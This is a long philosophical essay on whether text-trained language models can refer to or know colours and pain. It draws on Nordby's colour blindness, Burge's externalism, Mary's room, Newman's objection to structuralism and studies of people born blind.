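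He still knew a great deal about colours. Red looked very dark grey to him, nearly black, while yellow looked fairly light and blue and green were both mid-greys. As a child he memorised the colours of his clothes, mainly so that people would stop quizzing him. He also learned rules, for example that very dark glass is usually cobalt blue and slightly lighter glass is bottle green. At school the teacher put up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black, and he could not understand what difference she meant. Then, one dark autumn morning when the room lights were on, the vowels looked dark grey. At fourteen he looked at a tablecloth through a red plastic salad bowl and saw its pattern turn nearly white. He began planning spectacles with strips of coloured filter so that he could name any colour for himself.

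Some of his methods worked well enough to mislead people. He could sometimes read the hidden numbers in a colour-blindness test by tilting the printed plates, because the different inks reflect light differently. Covering the plate with a glossy transparent sheet prevented this. Once, while two colleagues were measuring his vision, he thought he could detect slight differences between hues, and they spent the day testing this. He tried every ploy he could think of to guess the hue, and they countered with mock changes and unexpected ones. By the end he had done no better than chance.

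Nordby is good evidence that someone can use colour words sensibly, and even do research on vision, without any of the experiences those words normally go with. He is weaker evidence about what Mary learns, because his knowledge was incomplete and Dennett could therefore say that he proves nothing. He also never came to see colour, so he could not compare his theories with the experience and report what they had left out. He knew that he was missing something largely because other people could do things that he couldn't, and told him so.

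His attempt to describe his own vision went better. For a first idea of it, he tells readers to think of a sharp black-and-white film, or of the way colours disappear at dusk. He warns that this leaves out his trouble with bright light and fine detail, but it gives readers with normal sight a fair idea of a world without colour, because nearly everyone has seen such films and been outdoors at nightfall. His readers could not offer him a similar comparison for red. A family friend who thought his parents had simply neglected to teach him the colour names kept trying to train him, but eventually had to give up.

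## Using the word "red" without having seen red

Knut Nordby never saw a colour, but when he told people what colour his clothes were, he was talking about the same colours as everyone else. It seems natural to say that he had the concept of red but knew less about it than most people. In 1979, the American philosopher Tyler Burge gave the best-known argument for describing people this way, using an example unrelated to colour.

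### Arthritis in the thigh

A man who has had arthritis in his ankles for years gets a pain in his thigh and tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread. The doctor explains that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so the man cannot have it in his thigh. In the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retelling, the man "relinquishes his view" and asks what else might be wrong.

Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers the trouble in his thigh. There he would say the same words to his doctor and be right, but he would not be thinking about arthritis, because the word he learned means something else. The two situations differ only in how other people use the word. So what a person thinks depends partly on the people around him, a view known as social externalism.

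Burge rejects the objection that the man has a private concept, "tharthritis", which covers joints and thighs, and is mistaken only about what the English word means. Ball (2009) sets out Burge's reasons in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*. If the man had been thinking about tharthritis all along, he ought to protest that he was right and that the doctor is quibbling about words, but he accepts that he was wrong. He and the doctor also agree that he has arthritis in his ankles, and he could agree with a doctor who speaks only Chinese that arthritis is a disease. Both agreements are hard to explain if he lacks the ordinary concept of arthritis. Even if he did have a private concept, he might have the ordinary one as well.

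Ball separates a concept from a conception, the set of beliefs that goes with the concept. The man's conception of arthritis is partly false. He still has the concept because he can use it in his thoughts and, as with any deferential concept, he lets his community settle what it applies to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he could believe that there were elms in the park, and he would have been wrong if the trees were beeches.

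### What Mary could already think

Many philosophers have thought that phenomenal concepts are different, because a human can normally possess one only after having the experience it is about. Ball argues that no concept meets this condition, and Michael Tye published nearly the same argument in the same year.

In her black-and-white room, Mary can say that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red. She can agree that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C, and she can wonder what seeing red is like. If "red" in these sentences expresses a concept she lacks, she must be using a substitute concept to think something else. Ball finds this substitute no more believable than tharthritis. After her release, Mary may say "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." That seems true, but it can be true only if she now knows the thing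 she used to wonder about.

The substitute would also give her absurdly many discoveries. For example, she would learn that what it is like to see red is not a number when she saw her first tomato. And since people with normal sight share her earlier beliefs about red, they would need both concepts and two sets of thoughts about red, but nobody notices having two sets.

One objection is that the real concept of an experience is private, and public words never express it. Ned Block, for example, introduced the letter "Q" for the felt quality of a pain he was having, and meant it to express a phenomenal concept. Ball replies that Pain-Mary, who has never felt pain, could read Block, come to believe that Q is painful, and defer to him about what else counts as Q. People who have felt plenty of pain make mistakes about it too. Many think that nausea is a kind of pain, and others correct them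 without assuming that they have a different concept.

When Mary sees the tomato, she might say, "This is what seeing red is like." In her room, she could already use "red" and "what seeing red is like". She could also use "this" to refer to whatever she was attending to in her own experience, so when she saw grey, she could truly say, "This is not what seeing red is like." On this account, only what "this" refers to is new.

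That explains why she could not have said the sentence truly before, but not why it should matter so much to her, which Ball leaves open. He thinks that there are no phenomenal concepts and that Jackson's argument therefore fails, because it depends on there being a thought that Mary could not entertain in her room. His view rules out only her gaining a concept, so she might still gain abilities, acquaintance or nothing at all.

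### Having a concept and mastering it

Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, grants for the sake of argument that Mary possesses the concept in her room, but says she has not mastered it. In his example, Josie is an expert chemist, while Joe has heard of atoms and molecules but can't explain what they are. Both may know that water is H₂O, since Joe has picked up the term and can rely on chemists, but only Josie knows it under concepts she has mastered.

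Under this distinction, Mary can learn something about seeing red from a reliable person, but she can know it only in Joe's way, not in Josie's. Suppose a friend looks at a tomato and says over the telephone, "This is what seeing red is like." Mary can believe her friend and be right. When she later says the same words in front of her own tomato, she may be stating only what she already knew, but on Alter's view she now grasps it with mastery.

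Tye had already objected that this would not be a discovery. In his example, he and a friend who is the world's leading authority on elms both know that a certain tree is an elm. If Tye later became the leading authority himself, he would not then discover that the tree was an elm. Alter replies with an example in which a trustworthy visitor tells a pre-Socratic philosopher that matter is energy. The visitor later teaches him the physics, and it seems fair to call what he gains a discovery.

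It does, but for a reason that does not apply to Mary. Ball points out in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that the philosopher learns many new facts along with the physics, while Alter says Mary learns none. After seeing red, Mary would also naturally say that she had never known what seeing red was like, whereas Putnam, after a course in botany, would not say that he had never known elms were trees.

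Ball also objects that mastery covers too many different things. A pianist with superb technique but no feeling and one who improvises brilliantly but cannot read music both fall short of full mastery, but saying so tells us very little about either. Mastery of a concept can include factual knowledge, sound inferences, familiarity with how other people use the word, the ability to recognise instances and the experience of having met some. People can therefore agree that Mary gains mastery of "red" but disagree about which of these she gains.

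This is a fair criticism of Alter, but the ragbag is useful for thinking about language models. A text-trained model is very different from Joe. It can draw most of the inferences people draw from "red", and it can explain how painters, physicists and traffic engineers use the word. But it cannot recognise red by sight, because it cannot see. It is more like a scholar who has read everything about the piano and never touched one, so a single measure of mastery would describe it badly.

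### A concept formed by looking

In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) gives a more exact account of what changes. He distinguishes several concepts that can all pick out the same quality, the way red looks. A person can think of it as the quality that red things typically cause in normal members of her community, or as the quality they typically cause in her. These are different qualities for anyone who, without knowing it, sees red things as others see green ones. She can also think of it as "this quality", meaning whichever one she is attending to.

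All three concepts pick out the quality by its relation to something else. The fourth, which Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept and labels *R*, picks it out by its intrinsic nature. Mary forms *R* by attending to her experience when she first sees red.

He illustrates the difference with shapes. Jill tells Jack she will show him her favourite shape, then shows him a circle. Jack can think that Jill's favourite shape is *this shape*, and he can also think that this shape is *a circle*. Only the second thought describes the shape, since the first would fit any shape she showed him.

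Mary's "This is what seeing red is like" can likewise express two thoughts. One is that the quality she is now attending to, whatever it is, is the one that red things cause in people. The other is that *R* is the quality that red things cause in people. If she had only the first thought, she would be like Jack before he noticed what shape he was looking at. Chalmers holds that she also has the second thought, and that she could not have had it in her room.

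Ball means his argument to apply to *R* as well, because if Mary can think it, she can name it, and other people can pick up the name and defer to her. He even thinks that a Mary with nobody to defer to could get the concept by stipulating that a word stands for whatever it is like to be in a certain brain state. Alter has a good answer to this. The new word may well pick out the right quality, but so might "John's favourite phenomenal quality", and nobody would suppose that this phrase tells Mary what red looks like.

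That seems right, and it favours Chalmers. But Chalmers assumes that no amount of reasoning from the physical facts would reveal what an experience is like. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that *R* is only another name for Lewis's ability to recognise and imagine red. The disagreement matters less for text-trained models than for physicalism, because Ball himself says that Mary's conception of red is impoverished before her release, without the images and memories that other people have. He does not count those images and memories as part of the concept.

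### Can a language model defer?

Burge's patient and Mary belong to a community that speaks English, whereas a language model has only processed what that community wrote. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) addresses this problem with an example set at a picnic. Ants crawling in the sand happen to trace out the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result.

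Suppose that Luke's only source on Peano is one short article containing that false claim. Nearly everything he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. So someone can use a word to refer to a thing without having met it or having any substantial true belief about it. A model trained on the same article gets the word from the same people. Critics say that a model receives only the forms of words, and that nobody could work out what words stand for from their forms alone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms come with histories, which can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories.

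Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and perhaps also on whether it has some minimal intention to use words as the community does. A child can have such an intention without being able to say so. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one.

Saul Kripke thought that names pass from speaker to speaker in a chain, and that each receiver must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has left the chain. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and so no intentions. But he thinks the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Training does this for a model, because it shapes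 the model to use words as its training texts use them. (If a user asks a chatbot to call an aardvark Napoleon, the user has done the naming.) Koch argues that the same goes for many general words. His claim is about what the words stand for, and he does not try to settle whether the model itself refers to anything.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this account of training. It argues that internet posts give a model only statistics about sequences of words, much as a shelf of philosophy books would give data to someone counting how often "and" occurs. It still concludes that ChatGPT's answers can be true or false, because the designers built ChatGPT to give true ones, and that a thermostat's reading of 70.3 degrees can be true for the same reason. The comparison with counting is weak because the number of "and"s could be the same whatever the books were about, whereas what a model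 learns to predict after "the capital of France is" depends on what people have written about France.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects the underlying assumption that a word's history is generally what makes it refer. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The word "water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, and the difference seems to lie in the histories of the two words. Ostertag draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another.

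History might settle *which* thing a word refers to, while something else is needed for the word to refer at all. Similarly, if a café has run out of coffee, that explains why a customer ordered tea rather than coffee, but not why she wanted a drink. If history plays only this limited role, Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to it does not show that a model's words refer, though they could still refer for some other reason.

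Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think the further requirement is an intention. For example, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means one. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must help to fix what her word meant. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

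On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, deference works in the same way. A reader who picks up the name "Peano" from a web page acquires a concept from that page, and the concept then explains how she uses the name. They argue that a model has no such concept. It operates on vectors and cannot register that they encode language rather than, say, proteins. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. They conclude that a model's outputs are strictly meaningless, and that readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

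The point about "bat" is wrong for current models. A token starts with a single vector, but each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in a sentence about cricket. This does not show that the model intends anything, but it makes ambiguity a poor reason to deny that it could.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine that the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would produce the same model. They use this case against a rival theory, on which a model's words have meaning because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The case is compatible with the view of Mandelkern and Linzen, who would expect the two models' words to refer to different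 things, just as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.

Burge's patient accepts correction because he thinks the doctor knows more about arthritis. A chatbot often accepts correction too, but sometimes from a user who is plainly mistaken, so it is not obviously relying on experts. This is a better reason to doubt that models defer. If deference requires believing that the other person knows more, Koch's appeal to training shows only that the model's usage matches ours.

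But matching may be enough for the words to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. So a machine with no intentions can pass meaning on, and the dispute is over how much it can rearrange the words before the meaning is lost. Models rearrange words a lot, but they keep names and common nouns attached to the same subjects so reliably that "arthritis" in a model's answer seems more likely to refer to arthritis than to nothing.

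### The word "pain" and the pain

If that is right, then when a model writes that burns cause pain, "pain" refers to pain and the sentence is true. This helps the defender of the second-hand embodiment argument answer anyone who says that the model's words are about nothing. But it doesn't support the claim that the model knows what a burn feels like, because the argument for reference works only if referring to something takes very little knowledge of it. Luke could refer to Peano on the basis of one false sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves say that models could be "totally incompetent" about the facts in some domain and still refer to the things in it.

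Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and over time he learns to exchange messages in English. Mandelkern and Linzen think most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes about him. If Izzy wrote that sunsets are often red, he would be right about sunsets too, but nobody would conclude that he knew what a sunset looked like.

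Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right, it would not follow that a model feels nothing. A baby can be in pain long before it has a word for it. Whether a system's words refer does not settle whether it knows what pain is like.

Ball's view is the most favorable to language models. On this view, a model that can think and defer at all could have the same concept of pain as everyone else. Pain-Mary also has that concept, but she would still be surprised by how it felt the first time she burned her hand.

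## Newman's objection to knowing only structure

Before her first burn, Pain-Mary knows many of the ways pain is related to other things. She knows that it follows injury, that people try to stop it, and that a burn usually hurts more than a scratch. This is *structural knowledge*, knowledge of how things are related without knowledge of what they are. Text contains a lot of it, so a defender of the second-hand embodiment argument might say that enough structural knowledge amounts to knowing the things themselves. Russell came to think that people could know only the structure of the physical world, but within a year the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that this would leave almost nothing to know.

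### Russell's claim

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell asks what people can know about events that nobody perceives, such as what happens in the air before a sound reaches the ear. He assumes that different perceptions have different causes, so if someone hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached her ear. The stimuli for notes of different pitch must therefore form a series, as the notes do, but we cannot know what the stimuli are like in themselves. When we reason about the causes of colours, "we must not use the blueness of blue", though we may use its difference from red or yellow. He concludes that whenever we infer something from our perceptions, we can validly infer only its structure.

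In Russell's sense, a map has the same structure as the region it shows, and a gramophone record has the same structure as the music. Russell thought physics dealt only with structure, so he thought a blind man could know all of it, and that the something more a sighted man knows is not part of physics.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, sums up Russell's view by saying that we know about unperceived things what a blind man could be told about a picture. This also fairly describes what a text-trained model might know about colour. Newman found Russell's division between structure and quality "very attractive" but did not think it was tenable.

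### The proof

Newman starts by defining sameness of structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the two people are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like an acquaintance. In general, a set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if there is a one-to-one map f from A to B such that, for all a and b in A, R holds between a and b exactly when S holds between f(a) and f(b).

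Suppose all we know about the world is that *some* relation gives it the structure W. Let (A, R) be a drawing with this structure, and let B be any collection with as many members as A.

1. Pair off the members of A with the members of B. This gives a one-to-one map f.
2. Let S hold between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. Because f is one-to-one, each pair in B comes from only one pair in A, so this definition never conflicts with itself.
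3. Then f satisfies the definition of sameness of structure, and (B, S) has structure W.

The only fact about B that the proof uses is its size. In one of Newman's examples, four people form a ring in which each knows only the two next to him. A spoon, a kettle, a lemon and a cat have the same structure under a relation S that holds only between the spoon and the kettle, the kettle and the lemon, the lemon and the cat, and the cat and the spoon. So if we know only that some relation on the world has structure W, we know little more than how many things there are.

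This can't be right as an account of physics. Newman's example is the question of whether matter consists of atoms, which he takes to be a question about structure. You could describe the London Underground by giving the layout of each station and then a map showing the stations as dots. Matter may or may not divide up in a similar way, and physicists had to look for evidence to find out. If they had been asking only whether *some* relation divides matter up like this, they wouldn't have needed to look, because such a relation always exists if there are enough things. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, object that we discover the world's structure, whereas on Russell's theory everything but the number of things follows from logic and set theory.

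Newman allows that a claim about structure can be informative when the relation is specified. For example, "These four people form a ring under acquaintance" could easily be false. It becomes trivial only when we drop acquaintance and say that they form a ring under some relation or other.

Russell seemed to concede the point in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928. He wrote that his own statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. But he said he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that people could perceive this kind of overlap among their own perceptions. So they knew at least one relation directly.

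Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks Russell conceded much less. In the letter, Russell remarks that a claim about the number of things is not quite so trivial if the number is finite. Landini believes he meant "not finite". Russell's construction of points in space-time puts events into a well-ordered series, one in which every selection of events has a first member. The number of events settles the order of such a series only if that number is finite, so with infinitely many events there would still be something to discover. Landini admits that the typed letter shows no sign of a missing "not". Even if he is right about what Russell meant, this reading doesn't help Russell much, since Newman's proof also covers infinite collections and every kind of structure.

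### Four hues on a circle

Colour is a good test of how much structure alone can tell us, because the relations between colours are easy to describe in detail. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are equally spaced on a circle in that order, so that each hue resembles its two neighbours equally and the opposite hue less. A reader who understands what similarity is has a diagram of this pattern with four unlabelled dots. Can she work out which dot is red?

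There are 24 ways to put the four names on the dots, and eight of them, including the correct one, preserve every similarity. "Red" can go on any of the four dots. "Yellow" must go on one of the two dots next to it, "green" must go opposite "red", and "blue" takes the remaining dot, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 labellings. These correspond to the four rotations and four reflections of a square. Each dot is named "red" in two of the eight, so similarity alone does not favour one dot over another. Knowing that red lies between blue and yellow helps only a reader who has already found blue and yellow.

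Real colours are less symmetrical. On an ordinary computer screen, yellow at its brightest is the lightest of the four hues, followed by green, red and blue. Suppose the reader also understands "lighter" and can see from the diagram which dots stand for lighter hues. Once she learns that yellow is the lightest, she can rule out six of the eight relabellings, because yellow and its opposite, blue, must stay where they are and only red and green can still swap. When she learns that green is lighter than red, she can rule out that swap too, and so she knows which dot is red.

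Because of these asymmetries, other people could discover that someone saw red where they saw green, and green where they saw red. If ripe tomatoes looked as light to her as grass looks to everyone else, she would disagree with them about which of the two was lighter. This is also a reason to doubt Russell's passing remark that such a difference would be "undiscoverable and harmless".

None of this answers Newman's objection, which applies when the reader doesn't know what "similar" and "lighter" stand for. She then knows only that some two relations fit this pattern. Four coins of different sizes arranged in a ring on a table also fit it, with "next to" in place of "similar" and "bigger than" in place of "lighter". If the colours had more asymmetries, a more elaborate arrangement of coins could still match them. So a lopsided structure can single out red only for someone who knows which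 relations it describes, since the same structure fits coins as well as colours.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, similarly distinguishes two readings of the objection. If Russell meant that we should replace every non-logical term in a theory with "some", we know only how many things there are. If he meant that our knowledge picks out a structure, it is far from trivial, because we know how things are related, though not which things they are. The reader with the unlabelled diagram has knowledge of this second kind because she already understands similarity.

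### The ways out

#### Allowing only natural relations

The relation between the spoon, the kettle, the lemon and the cat seems contrived because it is just a list of pairs. Newman calls such relations fictitious, and he considers the reply that the world's structure must come from a real relation. He imagines four events named a, α, β and γ, and asks for a real relation that connects a to each of the others and connects no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is one such relation. It is trivial, but it is more than a list, and he thinks a similar relation can be found for any number of events and any structure. The defender then has to require that the relation be *important*. But all we know about these relations is which things they connect, so we can't compare their importance.

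The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem in 1928. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, he wanted to define every scientific concept in purely structural terms, and had reduced his undefined relations to one, a remembered similarity between experiences. He saw that shuffling the experiences would give other relations with the same structure. So he required the relation to be "founded", meaning roughly that people could experience it and that it was natural, and he suggested treating "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call this absurd, and they seem right, since whether people can experience a relation is surely not a question for logic.

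Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi later tried to get the same result without restricting which relations count. They suggested adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the structural description. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their proposal needs the restriction after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Demopoulos has objected that scientific theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural.

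Even if this restriction worked, "some relation has this structure" still wouldn't be a claim about colours. Banning lists and alphabets would make the claim informative, but a natural relation such as being bigger than another coin could still satisfy it.

#### Keeping the words for what we observe

Another option is to replace only some of the terms with "some". Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, showed how to do this in 1929. Write a theory as Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ), where the O's are terms for things people can observe and the T's are theoretical terms. Its Ramsey sentence is

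∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ).

For example, "germs cause fever, and boiling destroys them" becomes "there is something that causes fever and that boiling destroys". The word "germs" is gone, but "fever" and "boiling" keep their ordinary meanings and connect the sentence to the world.

Demopoulos and Friedman argue that Newman's objection comes back in a milder form. If a theory is consistent and all its implications about observable things are true, then set theory guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is true, provided the right number of things exist. So the Ramsey sentence adds only a claim about how many things there are to the theory's claims about observations. Any two theories that agree about observations would be equally true, which is not what Russell wanted. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that this kind of structuralism is a form of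 anti-realism.

Some defenders would also keep "mixed" terms such as "extended", which apply to both tables and electrons. The construction can otherwise arrange the unobservable things freely, but these terms require it to get the sizes of those things right. Demopoulos replies that the result is still only the theory's observational content plus a claim about how many things there are.

The problem is worse for a text-trained model. The O's are terms that someone understands by observing things, and a text-trained model can observe at most tokens. If we keep the terms for tokens and replace everything else with "some", the model has learned only that the text runs in such-and-such a way and that there are enough other things in the world. That is very close to what the critics say. A person can also keep "red" and "warm", but only because she has seen and felt things, so a defender of the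 second-hand embodiment argument can't use this solution.

#### Knowing one relation directly

Newman thought that Russell would have to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, which Newman called causal proximity. It holds between events that happen near each other or overlap in space and time. We could then make an informative claim about the unperceived world by describing its structure *with respect to causal proximity*. Russell's letter proposes much the same solution, and *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that it was available to him all along, since he held that people perceive some relations.

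Newman saw two problems. People presumably learn what proximity is from their own perceptions, so they have to stretch the concept a long way to apply it inside an atom. And if one relation counts as directly known, it is fair to ask why other things shouldn't. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that answers to Newman "give up the spirit" of the view they are meant to save.

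This is still the most promising answer to Newman's objection for a text-trained model. If a model can be acquainted with anything, it might know *resembles* and *before* from the tokens themselves. It would then know roughly as much as the reader with the unlabelled diagram, and more than someone who knows only that there is "some relation". But no token is lighter than another, so the model would have to learn about lightness from descriptions.

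As with Luke and Peano, a word's causal history may also settle what it refers to, even if no one, including the model, knows that history. But Newman was asking what we can *know*, and a causal link that the model knows nothing about does not obviously add to its knowledge.

### What text leaves out

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, September 2026) compares a language to a codebook, which lets people send short codes in place of long messages because everyone has a copy. Each word is an index to one entry. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, whereas a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand, and the word is enough only because the listener already has an entry for cars. On this account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, but not the content of the entries, which the senses supply. A model without senses can recover the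 structure of the codebook, but has to infer what belongs in each entry from the entries around it.

They also point out that people's entries differ more than people realise. One study they cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people for common nouns such as "penguin", although each speaker assumed that the others shared her own. People still manage to converse, which suggests that much successful talk depends only on the relations between entries.

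The description seems right to me, but Newman's objection shows where it needs care. The relations in text are among *words*, such as which words occur near each other. These are particular relations that anyone can check by counting, so claims about them are not trivial. Claiming that they match relations among colours or pains goes further. Text does state some of those relations outright, for instance when someone writes that orange resembles red, but then "resembles" is another index, and the model needs an entry for it too.

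Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues for a much stronger conclusion, that language models cannot understand what they write. He treats a language as a one-to-one map from a set of concepts to a set of words. Training gives a model the words and the probability of each word in each context, but neither the concepts nor the map. Two communities in very different worlds, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, might have no concepts in common but the same number of them. Since words are arbitrary, both communities might use the same words, with probabilities that match as closely as you like. Training on either community's text would then produce the same model, and nothing in it could determine whether a word stood for the human concept or the ant one. Nissani calls this an "inherent ambiguity barrier".

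This argument resembles Newman's but requires more than he proved. Newman's construction guarantees that some relation on the ants' concepts has the right pattern, but not that ants who lived by those concepts would ever write *Moby-Dick*, word for word, about something else. Nissani derives this further claim from the principle that whatever exists is possible. But the existence of the human community shows only that one community can produce such text, not that another could do so with entirely different concepts. For simplicity, he also leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, though he doubts that they would make a difference.

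The argument is much harder to dismiss if we make a smaller change and imagine, instead of ants, people whose colours look different from ours but stand in all the same relations of similarity and lightness. Their libraries could be identical to ours, and a model trained on theirs would then be identical to one trained on ours. Each model's words might still refer to the right things, because of where its text came from. But neither model could know how red looks in one community rather than the other, since both would have learned the same things. A human reader could not tell from the books which community had written them either, but she would know how red looks to her.

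### When a match does some work

Researchers have found that the arrangement of colour words inside some language models partly matches the arrangement of the colours themselves. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when such a match would make a model's internal states about colours, and not only about words. He argues that the match is not enough, because structural matches are easy to find, and he cites Newman among the sources of this worry. A match can determine what a state is about only if the system *exploits* it, which he breaks down into two conditions.

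One condition is that the system's processing must depend on the internal relation. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and their shades may well match something outside the head, but nothing in the brain responds to the difference. The other condition is that the match must help to explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances in a frog's pattern of brain activity might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help to explain the frog's success at catching flies. The place cells in a rat's brain are a better example. Each responds to a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, rats use this pattern to find a short route.

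There is some evidence that language models meet the condition about processing. Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions about capital cities, and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the one they receive. The model answers "Warsaw" with this step and "Poland" without it. Adding the same vector while the model was dealing with China pushed the answer towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

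Success is harder to judge because it depends on what the model's task is. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland, but it is as good as ever at predicting what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks training determines the task. A model trained only to predict text has no other task, but rewarding it for true answers makes being right about Poland part of its task. Either way, the model may get its answers by matching the statistics of words, and those statistics may resemble the world only because people mostly write about the world as it is.

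Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital, so the pattern of words may differ from the pattern of capitals. A researcher could adjust a model's internal states to fit one pattern better, then the other, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues have done part of this with geography. When they pushed two models' internal states away from a city's true coordinates, the models got worse at naming its country. But they did not compare this with the effect of the word statistics. They also marked the answers against the facts, although both models had been trained only to predict text. Williams leaves open the empirical question of whether text-trained models exploit matches with the real world.

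The same experiment should be possible for colour. "Red" and "green" often occur together, because of traffic lights and Christmas, although the hues are far apart. If a model did better when its states for "red" and "green" were further apart than the word statistics would put them, this would be good evidence that it was using the structure of colours. It would also answer Newman's objection as far as *aboutness* is concerned, because the relation would be singled out by explaining the model's success as well as by having the right pattern.

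A model would not learn how red looks from people's ratings of its answers about colour. The raters can check with their own eyes whether turquoise is closer to blue than to red. But if colours looked different to one rater than they do to everyone else, and all the relations between them were the same, that rater would give exactly the same ratings.

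## What people born blind know about colour and appearance

People born blind have only heard and read about colours, so on this subject they are the closest human counterpart to a text-trained model. Empiricist philosophers, who held that ideas come from experience, expected them to know very little about colour. David Hume thought that our simple ideas copy earlier impressions, and that a blind man can therefore form no notion of colours. John Locke allowed that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow". But as Kim, Elli and Bedny recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), he thought the person might take the word to mean how marigolds feel.

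Locke predicted that words would never teach a blind person what yellow looks like, and that whatever the person did learn about yellow would be shallow. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny says many people still share his intuition that a blind person could learn arbitrary facts about colours but would miss any deeper understanding (quoted in National Eye Institute, 2021). Nobody has found a good way to test the first prediction, but researchers can test the second, and it has turned out to be largely wrong.

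### A blind child and a bowl of fruit

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old. Kelli knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can detect them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She had avoided the mistake Locke predicted, since someone who thought that yellow was a texture would expect to feel it with her fingers. Other researchers found that blind adults know that red and orange resemble each other and differ from blue and green.

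Andrew Connolly, Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill found a limit to this in 2007 when they compared blind and sighted people's judgements of how similar common objects are. The judgements matched closely, with a correlation above 0.88 where 1 would be a perfect match, but blind people were less likely to take colour into account. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, note that most of Connolly's blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

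### Thirty animals on Braille cards

Kim and colleagues ran a much more detailed test. They recruited 20 adults blind from birth at a 2016 convention of the National Federation of the Blind in Florida, and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people answered some of the questions online to provide a standard for comparison. The blind participants read animal names on Braille cards and the sighted ones read them in print. Both groups ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. They also picked the odd one out from sets of three by shape, and said whether various animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

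When Kim and colleagues averaged the size and height orderings within each group, the results were nearly identical. Individuals differed more. A typical blind participant gave half the animals the same size rank as the online group, while a typical sighted participant matched 81 per cent. This is a harsh measure, because one misplaced animal pushes others out of position, but the gap is large. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos. Only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

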